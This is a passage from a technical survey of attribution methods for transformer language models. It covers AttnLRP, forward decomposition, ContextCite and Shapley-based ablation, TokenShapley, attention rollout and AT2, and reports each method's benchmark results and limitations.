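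Normalisation layers divide a vector by its standard deviation or a similar measure of its size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so a linear approximation at the actual input assigns almost no relevance to the input and nearly all of it to the approximation's bias term. *XAI for Transformers* treats the divisor as a constant, which lets relevance pass through. AttnLRP keeps this rule and derives it from an approximation around zero.

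### The cost of one backward pass

For a linear layer, the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ is the same as input times gradient. A program therefore needs to change only some of the non-linear operations. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, rewrite these operations so that their outputs stay the same but their derivatives change. For a product $ab$, the program computes

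$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

The result is still $ab$, but the software ignores the constant half when it differentiates. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then $b/2$, and multiplying it by $a$ gives half the product, as the AttnLRP rule requires. The softmax rule already equals input times gradient, so it needs no change. One ordinary backward pass then yields all the scores. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP toolbox, which computes the relevance explicitly at each layer.

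*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies rules to the individual operations that the differentiation software records, so the rules do not depend on a particular model design.

AttnLRP needs no more passes than the plain gradient and far fewer than Integrated Gradients, so it is practical to compute scores while a model is running. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these scores to reduce hallucination in multimodal models.

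Memory limits AttnLRP more than time does. Its backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, although recomputing some of them saves memory. On four graphics processors with 40 gigabytes each, AttnLRP ran out of memory on long prompts with Llama 2 70B, while methods that only rerun the model could handle the full 4,096 tokens. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP toolbox LXT, LRP is also patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

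### Deletion tests and single neurons

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 2 7B by replacing tokens with zero embeddings, once starting from the highest score and once from the lowest. They measured the area between the two logit curves, so a larger number means the method better separated important tokens from unimportant ones. They ran this test on classifying IMDB film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, with 4,000 texts for each task.

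| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 points | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP outperforms LRP with constant attention weights by margins well above the standard errors, which are at most 0.15. This supports passing relevance through the attention weights, although the usual doubts about deletion tests and zero embeddings apply.

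AttnLRP also assigns relevance to every neuron inside the network. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues looked for the neurons most relevant to the word "Arctic" after the prompt "The ice bear lives in the". One of them was most active on sentences about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This intervention tests how the neurons affect the output, which attribution alone does not, but amplifying the second neuron could by itself explain much of the change.

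### Forward decomposition

Forward decomposition methods work in the opposite direction. They split the model's internal vectors into parts that belong to different input tokens and follow those parts towards the output.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit. The final vector in the residual stream is a sum of attention and feed-forward updates, so the logit is also a sum, with one term for each update. ALTI-Logit splits each attention term by the positions that supplied the information, then divides each position's contribution among the input tokens that make up its vector. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". By that layer, the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first of these positions and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its score is 10 ×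 ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward terms back to tokens, so part of the logit remains unassigned.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) includes the feed-forward networks. At every position, it keeps a separate vector for each input token and passes all of these vectors through each layer. At activation functions, it multiplies them by the ratio of output to input, much as LRP does. The paper tests the method on BERT, an older language model, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Masking the highest-scoring words reduced accuracy, averaged over different amounts of masking, to 41% with DecompX's scores and 64% with those of Integrated Gradients.

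DecompX needs up to a million vectors in each layer for a 1,000-token text, and Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test it even on GPT-2. Both forward methods also hold the attention weights constant, so, like the older version of LRP, they miss how tokens influence those weights.

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with two versions of LRP and two gradient methods, but not with DecompX, on subject-verb agreement in about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are old", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Every test sentence had at least one such distracting noun between the subject and the verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input tokens, using only sentences where the model preferred the correct form. The table gives the share of sentences in which part of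 the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
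| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on the Llama models, but ALTI-Logit was the best on GPT-2, where AttnLRP also did worse than the older LRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components. Two of them also worked on AttnLRP, which makes its poor result on GPT-2 more credible. Users therefore cannot assume that the best method for one model family will be the best for another.

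The study assumes, based on grammar rather than measurements of the model, that relevance should fall on the subject. The distracting nouns make this assumption more reasonable, because a model that relied on the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb. Even so, on Llama 3.2 1B only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject. Labelling every positively scored token as part of the subject was less accurate than labelling tokens at random.

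The labels used to score an attribution method can matter as much as the method itself. Ferrando and colleagues labelled the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different one. They reported a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the best-placed correct token) of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with corrected labels.

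### Relevance lost to position

A transformer gets word order from a positional encoding. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding, while most current ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object that earlier LRP methods never assign relevance to positional information. This omission violates conservation in models that add position vectors. In models with rotary encoding, they argue, it makes the scores unfaithful on tasks that depend heavily on position.

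The fix treats each input as a token paired with its positions. For an added position vector, the epsilon rule is enough to divide relevance between token and position. If one number in the token embedding is 3, the matching number in the position vector is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, the token receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. For rotary encoding, the method treats the rotation in each layer as an extra input and assigns it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. It then adds the positive relevance of the token and of its position in every layer. Because this drops the negative values, the final scores no longer add up to the target, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

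The improvement on Llama 3 8B was small. On multiple-choice questions, one deletion measure rose from 0.365 with AttnLRP to 0.377 with the new method, and on Wikipedia text it rose from 0.559 to 0.562. A second measure, an error, fell by about 8% on the questions and 3% on the Wikipedia text. The paper's largest claimed gain, a 51% lower error on a small Llama model, came from a version that uses only positional relevance. The full method reduced that error by 39%.

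Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in most of the language tests, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier methods had lost an important signal. However, rotated queries and keys depend on the words as well as their positions, so some of what the method labels as positional may be ordinary attention to content.

### Relevance in mixture-of-experts layers

AttnLRP's rules also apply to the router of a mixture-of-experts model. For each selected expert, the product rule splits the relevance equally between the expert's output and its router weight. The softmax and epsilon rules then carry the router weight's half back through the router scores to the layer's input.

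Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer. The model answered questions about short passages, and they checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the passage. They began with the older LRP rules and replaced them for one type of layer at a time.

| Rules in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older LRP rules throughout | 0.50 |
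| AttnLRP rules for attention | 0.70 |
| Also for products inside the feed-forward networks | 0.78 |
| Also for the router | 0.96 |

The router rule therefore brought one of the two largest gains. This test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model may also use words outside the answer. On a second measure, the overlap between the positive scores and the answer, AttnLRP reached 0.72, while a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time reached 0.83. Mixtral is the largest model in these accuracy tests. The 2025 comparisons include no model above 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models now in use.

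The rules do not cover the selection of experts. In the earlier example of four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, relevance flows only to the scores of 2 and 1. A word may matter because it kept the third expert from replacing the second, but AttnLRP assigns the word no relevance for that. However, LRP uses only the actual run, so it avoids the changes of experts that break completeness in Integrated Gradients.

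Other work on mixture-of-experts models assigns credit to their components rather than to input tokens. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) scores the neurons inside experts, taking the router's probabilities into account. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicts the effect of replacing one expert with another. Its predictions improved when it corrected for how the replacement changes which experts later layers select, but finer sampling left most of the error. No relevance rule yet appears to credit an input token for changing which experts run.

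## ContextCite: removing text and measuring the change

Ablation reruns the model with part of the input removed, instead of working back from the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the text supplied along with a question. It splits the text into sources, usually sentences, and estimates each source's effect from a few dozen reruns, each with a random set of sources removed.

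Ablation can find a source that the model misread, whereas a search for supporting text would miss it. In a sample from *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, the prompt gave a baseball player's birth date as 28 March 1969, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1968. Nothing in the prompt supports 1968, but removing the line with the date might still change what the model writes.

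### Leave-one-out and repeated facts

Leave-one-out, the simplest ablation method, removes one source at a time and measures the drop in the log-probability of the original response:

$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the full context and $s_i$ the source removed. The model doesn't write a new response, so each score needs only one forward pass. One more pass gives the log-probability for the full context.

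The method fails when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question. The table gives made-up values for the rise in the answer's log-probability compared with a prompt that has neither passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| Both | 4 |

Removing A from the full prompt leaves the value at 4 because B still states the fact. A therefore scores 0, and so does B for the same reason. An investigator would conclude that neither passage mattered, although removing both lowers the value by 4. This often happens in retrieval-augmented generation, because a search returns several documents on the same subject.

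Shapley values, from game theory, avoid the problem by measuring what a source adds to every possible set of other sources:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, and $v(S)$ is the value when the prompt contains only the sources in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before source $i$. In the example, A adds 4 to the empty set and 0 to the set containing B. Each case has a weight of ½, so A scores 2, and B scores 2 for the same reason. The scores add up to 4, as completeness requires.

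### Sampling Shapley values

A context with $n$ sources has $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 sources and a trillion for 40. The usual shortcut is to add the sources one at a time in $M$ random orders and average the change each source makes across those orders. This takes about $Mn$ evaluations.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound on the sampling error. If all values lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within

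$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the exact Shapley value for the function that they sample. They use 50 orderings for contexts of about 10 sources. At 95% confidence, the bound is then 0.49$B$, or nearly half of the whole range. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1$B$ would take about 1,200 orderings and 12,000 evaluations. This is a worst case, and typical errors should be smaller.

Chen and colleagues can run many evaluations because they replace the language model with a 3-million-parameter network trained on human labels of supporting sentences. Their scores therefore estimate how useful a sentence is for answering the question, rather than its effect on a particular model's answer. Leave-one-out with the same network was faster than Shapley sampling and, because it has no sampling noise, sometimes more accurate on their benchmarks. However, it gave duplicated sentences scores near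 zero, so the extra computation for Shapley values is easiest to justify when sources overlap.

Using whole documents as sources also reduces the number of subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does this, but the computation is still feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a value function for which exact Shapley values take little compute. It divides the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by the best support it contains for each point. If an answer has one key point, and two sources support it with scores of 4 and 3, they receive credit of 2.5 and 1.5. This shares credit sensibly between overlapping sources, but a source can earn credit for supporting an answer that the model would have given without it.

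### How ContextCite works

ContextCite replaces the full set of subsets with a small random sample and a linear model fitted to the results. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources. A standard program finds the sentence boundaries.
2. Sample random ablations. Each is a list $v$ of ones and zeros that keeps or removes every source with probability ½.
3. For each ablation, run the model on the remaining text and compute the probability $p$ of the original response. Convert it to log-odds, $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
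4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present.
5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

The linear model, known as a surrogate because it stands in for the language model, is $\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_j w_j v_j$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \hat{g}(v_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

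The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. There are often fewer ablations than sources, so without this penalty many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the weather in Antarctica and a context of 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, ContextCite found two sentences that accounted for most of Llama 3 8B's response. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone, so a linear model fitted well.

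The number of ablations required grows roughly as $k \log d$, where $d$ is the total number of sources and $k$ is the number that affect the response. If $k$ stays the same, going from 100 sources to 10,000 only doubles the number of ablations.

The linear model is less accurate when passages repeat the same fact. If the values for passages A and B are log-odds, an ordinary least-squares fit to all four cases gives a constant of 1 and a weight of 2 for each passage. These weights match the Shapley values, but the model predicts 1 with neither passage, 3 with either one alone and 5 with both, while the true values are 0, 4 and 4.

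With ten copies of the fact, a random ablation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing them all, so a sample of 32 ablations has a 3% chance of including such a case. In the other 97% of samples, at least one copy always remains and every copy scores zero, although each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity fails when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest checking the surrogate on a few held-out ablations. That check would probably miss the error here, because nearly every held-out ablation would also leave at least one copy in place.

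### Results from 2024

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing many sources at once. It removes new random sets of sources, adds up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response.

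The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The contexts averaged 32 sentences for news summaries (CNN DailyMail), 42 for questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA) and 166 for questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA). The tests attributed each sentence of a response separately and held the preceding sentences fixed, as in Nguyen's prompt-conditioned contract.

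With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, summed attention weights, gradient size and text similarity, and more ablations could improve it. Summed attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When only one piece of text is removed ($k = 1$), ContextCite can at best equal leave-one-out, which by definition finds the largest drop from a single removal. ContextCite also beat the methods it was compared with in a smaller test on Llama 3 70B.

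ContextCite also found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar linear model but weights the ablations so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. The difference was largest with few ablations.

With individual words as sources, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, but its scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than they did for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

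ContextCite also used the scores to check answers. For 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, it showed Llama 3 8B only the highest-scoring sources for its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's probability of "yes" separated correct from incorrect answers better than when it saw the whole context. Ablation only selects the sources in this method, and the model detects wrong answers by reading those sources again. Researchers have also used ablation to find malicious instructions hidden in the context.

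### TokenShapley: scores for single tokens

A sentence can contain several facts, so a user may want to know where one number or name in an answer came from. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives each context token a score for each response token, using a simpler predictor in place of the language model.

For each context token, the method stores the token and a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a response token, it computes a vector for the question and the response so far, and finds the most similar stored vectors. The tokens stored with those vectors vote on the next token. The value of a set of context tokens is 1 if its nearest neighbours vote for the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. Tokens outside the nearest neighbours cannot change the vote, so the method can compute exact Shapley values without trying every subset. Computing time grows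 at most with the square of the number of context tokens.

Two of the datasets mark important words in an answer and label the passage each came from. The table shows the percentage of times each method chose the correct passage. The competing method, by Phukan and colleagues, compares the model's internal vectors for context and response tokens.

| Method | QuoteSum, Mistral 7B | QuoteSum, Yi 6B | Verifiability-Granular, Mistral 7B | Verifiability-Granular, Yi 6B |
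|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 92.2 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Internal vectors, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 80.7 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Internal vectors, as first reported | 90.0 | 89.2 | 77.7 | 77.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 11–23% matches the gaps between the first two rows. Compared with the figures that Phukan and colleagues originally reported, the gain is only 2 to 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, TokenShapley and ContextCite with 256 ablations had almost equal F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.417 and 0.412.

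These tests compare the scores with labelled evidence. In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences each method selected from news articles and measured the effect on the model. ContextCite with 64 ablations did better than TokenShapley. Its removals lowered the log-probability by 1.38 on Llama 3 and 1.48 on Mistral, compared with 1.01 and 1.33 for TokenShapley. ContextCite has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to this kind of change.

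TokenShapley's values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour predictor. The method never runs the language model with the token removed, so it can credit a matching word even if the model answered from memory. It also relies on exact matches, so "twelve" in the context cannot receive positive credit for "12" in the answer.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a chosen response, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a separate model, called an energy-based surrogate, on text alone. The surrogate takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the energy, which is low when the two belong together. It is trained on 20,000 prompts with the target model's responses. Responses from people and other models, along with mismatched fragments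 of prompts and responses, serve as contrasting examples.

A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that led to a given response sentence. Training rewards it for selecting few sentences, with low energy between the selected sentences and the response sentence and high energy between the remaining sentences and the response sentence. Once trained, it scores a new prompt in a single pass without querying the target model.

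The paper compares the surrogate's 20,000 training queries with the number used by a text-only version of LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to random ablations. LIME used 1,000 queries to the target model per prompt, so it would reach 20,000 after 20 prompts. This comparison favours the surrogate, since the prompts had only about 15 sentences. A method that needs 32 queries per prompt would reach 20,000 after 625 prompts. The surrogate also needs new training for each target model, and the paper describes the tested versions as specific to their tasks.

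### Answers from memory

The surrogate's faithfulness test shows a difficulty with all ablation. The researchers gave the target models lists of facts from Wikipedia infoboxes and told them to write short biographies using only those facts. They then ran each model again, once with only the sentences that the surrogate had selected and once with everything else. A separate classifier scored each new text from 0 (contradicts the original response sentence) to 1 (implies it).

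| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences only | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| All sentences except those selected | 0.512 | 0.572 |
| Gap | 0.108 | 0.228 |

The scores in the second row should be much lower if the selected sentences were the only source of the fact. The paper attributes the high scores to the models' ability to generate plausible text from memory. The text-only version of LIME had slightly larger gaps (0.131 and 0.250), but its scores after removal were also above 0.5.

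Memory is probably only part of the explanation. The scale has no neutral category, so a biography that omits the fact can still score well above zero. The score of 0.512 therefore doesn't mean Llama remembered half of the facts.

A second measure in the paper supports this reading. It is the log-probability of the original sentence, scaled so that an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. Removing the facts whose wording matched the response sentence lowered Llama's score on this measure to 0.197, although its classifier score was still 0.542. Removing the surrogate's selections left the log-probability score at 0.534, so the surrogate had probably missed sentences that mattered. The log-probability measure favours methods that match exact wording, but the contrast shows how much the apparent role of memory depends on the choice of measure.

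A source can also score low because the model can supply the same fact from memory. Removing the source then changes little, even if the model used it in the original run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that such a source may still support the statement. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B read an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and correctly named the Liberal Party as his party, but the highest-scoring sentence received only 0.04. The model may have known the answer, or the article may have stated it several times, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

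A detector that treats low scores as a sign of hallucination would therefore raise false alarms on well-known or often repeated facts. It could also flag a statement that depends on the context only through an earlier part of the response, such as the second sentence in "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old". CAGE traces this kind of link.

Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

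### Costs for short and long prompts

The table shows the estimated number of forward passes needed to explain one response. It assumes 25 tokens per sentence, so a 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences and a 100,000-token prompt has 4,000.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, single tokens | 1,001 | 100,001 |
| Leave-one-out, sentences | 41 | 4,001 |
| Exact Shapley values, sentences | about $10^{12}$ | about $10^{1204}$ |
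| Shapley values from 50 orderings, sentences | about 2,000 | about 200,000 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 | 32 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 256 | 256 |

Each pass over the longer prompt also takes more computation. Leaving out one sentence at a time requires the model to process about 40,000 tokens in total for the short prompt and 400 million for the long one, 10,000 times as many. ContextCite removes half of the text on average, so 32 ablations require about 16,000 tokens for the short prompt and 1.6 million for the long one. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only contexts that fit in Llama 3 8B's window of 8,192 tokens, and 32 ablations may be too few for 4,000 sentences.

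TokenShapley and the energy-based surrogate need no ablation runs for a new prompt. However, the surrogate as built accepts at most 24 prompt sentences, so it would cut off even the shorter prompt.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses three shortcuts to reduce the computation leave-one-out needs. It reuses stored calculations for the text before each removed source, which made the method about 1.6 times as fast. It removes whole paragraphs first, then examines sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It also uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 and 0.88, respectively, with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

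Together, the shortcuts gave speedups of more than 300 times. With the same amount of computation, their results were closer to exact leave-one-out scores than ContextCite's, although this comparison favours methods designed to approximate leave-one-out. Training attention-based scores to predict the effects of ablations can also save computation.

The paragraph shortcut relies on the assumption that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA, which suggests that sentences in the same paragraph seldom repeated the decisive fact. But if two retrieved documents state the same fact, removing either one changes little, and the shortcut may discard both before examining any of their sentences.

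## AT2: attention weights as a cheap substitute

A language model already computes attention weights for every token it generates, so using them as attribution scores requires no ablation or backward pass. Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. These weights look like attribution scores: if a head gives "France" a weight of 0.6 just before the model writes "Paris", then "France" seems to be the important word.

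Attention weights alone are unreliable explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which first uses ablations to learn which attention heads to rely on. It keeps most of the reduction in computation that attention weights offer.

### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about using attention as an explanation concerned recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a vector at each step. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a prediction.

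*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. On IMDB film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were 0.21 or lower. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than either did with attention. The correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.67 in a model that processed each word separately, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises when the vectors mix information from several words.

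Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights produce different predictions. They shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where changing the weights altered positive predictions, perhaps because a few words are decisive.

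Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, so the news task cannot test whether attention explains a model's predictions. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights varied widely between these models on negative diabetes cases, so the alternative weights found there are less surprising.

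They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original predictions with different attention weights, which worked on several tasks. On IMDB, an adversarial model with substantially different weights reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. They also fixed the weights from each kind of model inside a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights.

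The two papers used "explanation" in different senses. Jain and Wallace meant an account of which inputs were responsible for the output, so several incompatible accounts of one prediction are a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the word can also mean a plausible account, and one plausible account does not refute another. Attribution needs the stricter sense, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Their results with a simpler network showed that the original weights contain useful information about words, but its success with those weights does not prove that the original model's predictions depended on the highlighted words.

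### Mixing between layers

Transformers stack many attention layers, which makes the mixing problem worse because a weight in a late layer applies to a vector that already combines information from several tokens. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector past the attention step, and attention weights don't include that contribution.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, corrects for both. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual path, and multiplies the layers together:

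$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second attends to the first with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.4 in layer 2. Correcting for the residual path halves these to 0.4 and 0.2. The first token then contributes 0.2 of the final vector directly and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 through the second position, where 0.8 is that position's corrected weight on itself in layer 2. Its total share is 0.52, compared with a raw layer 2 weight of 0.4.

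Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a larger model trained to classify sentiment, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

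Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on models that could attend in both directions. In a model that generates text from left to right, every later position can attend to the early tokens, so rollout gives them more weight whatever they contain. If the second token in the example retained a share of 0.6 in each of ten layers, its final share would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and the rest would go to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for this before applying rollout to left-to-right models.

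*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the evaluation of rollout for comparing it only with other uses of attention weights, and proposed a method that adds gradients and relevance propagation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only to describe the paths that attention provides, not as an exact account of how the vectors change.

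Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) suggests how much such non-linear steps can matter. It studies models that predict each word from a weighted sum of vectors, with weights that can be negative. The attributed contributions matched the measured effects of removal to numerical precision in the fully linear versions, but in a version with a feed-forward network, the rank correlation fell to around 0.8 and the median contribution was off by 43–48%.

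### Value vectors and attention sinks

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a head adds at position $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} \, f(x_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight on position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at that position after the head's value and output transformations. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure each position's contribution by the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$. If a comma has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.08. If "France" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, it contributes 0.4, five times as much.

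Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. The token that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). They also used attention in a German–English translation model to match each word with its translation. With the best layer for each method, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths. Length is still an incomplete measure of influence, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and a long vector may have no effect on the logit under study.

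BERT's separator is an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token acts as a sink in models that write from left to right, and strong delimiters and other tokens with little meaning can too. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the weight on the first token starts low and rises sharply at about layer 2, where the length of the vector entering the layer also jumps.

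Ignoring the first token does not exclude every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks, and these can occur anywhere in the text. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, so taking vector length into account reduces their apparent importance without requiring a list of them.

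### How AT2 learns from ablations

Averaging over heads, as rollout does, hides differences between them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model was told not to use a certain word. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Individual heads can be more informative. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the field goals in an American football report, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the answer, while a head in layer 6 gave its highest weights to apparently unrelated words.

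AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. A source $s$ can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage, and its score for a response $Y$ is

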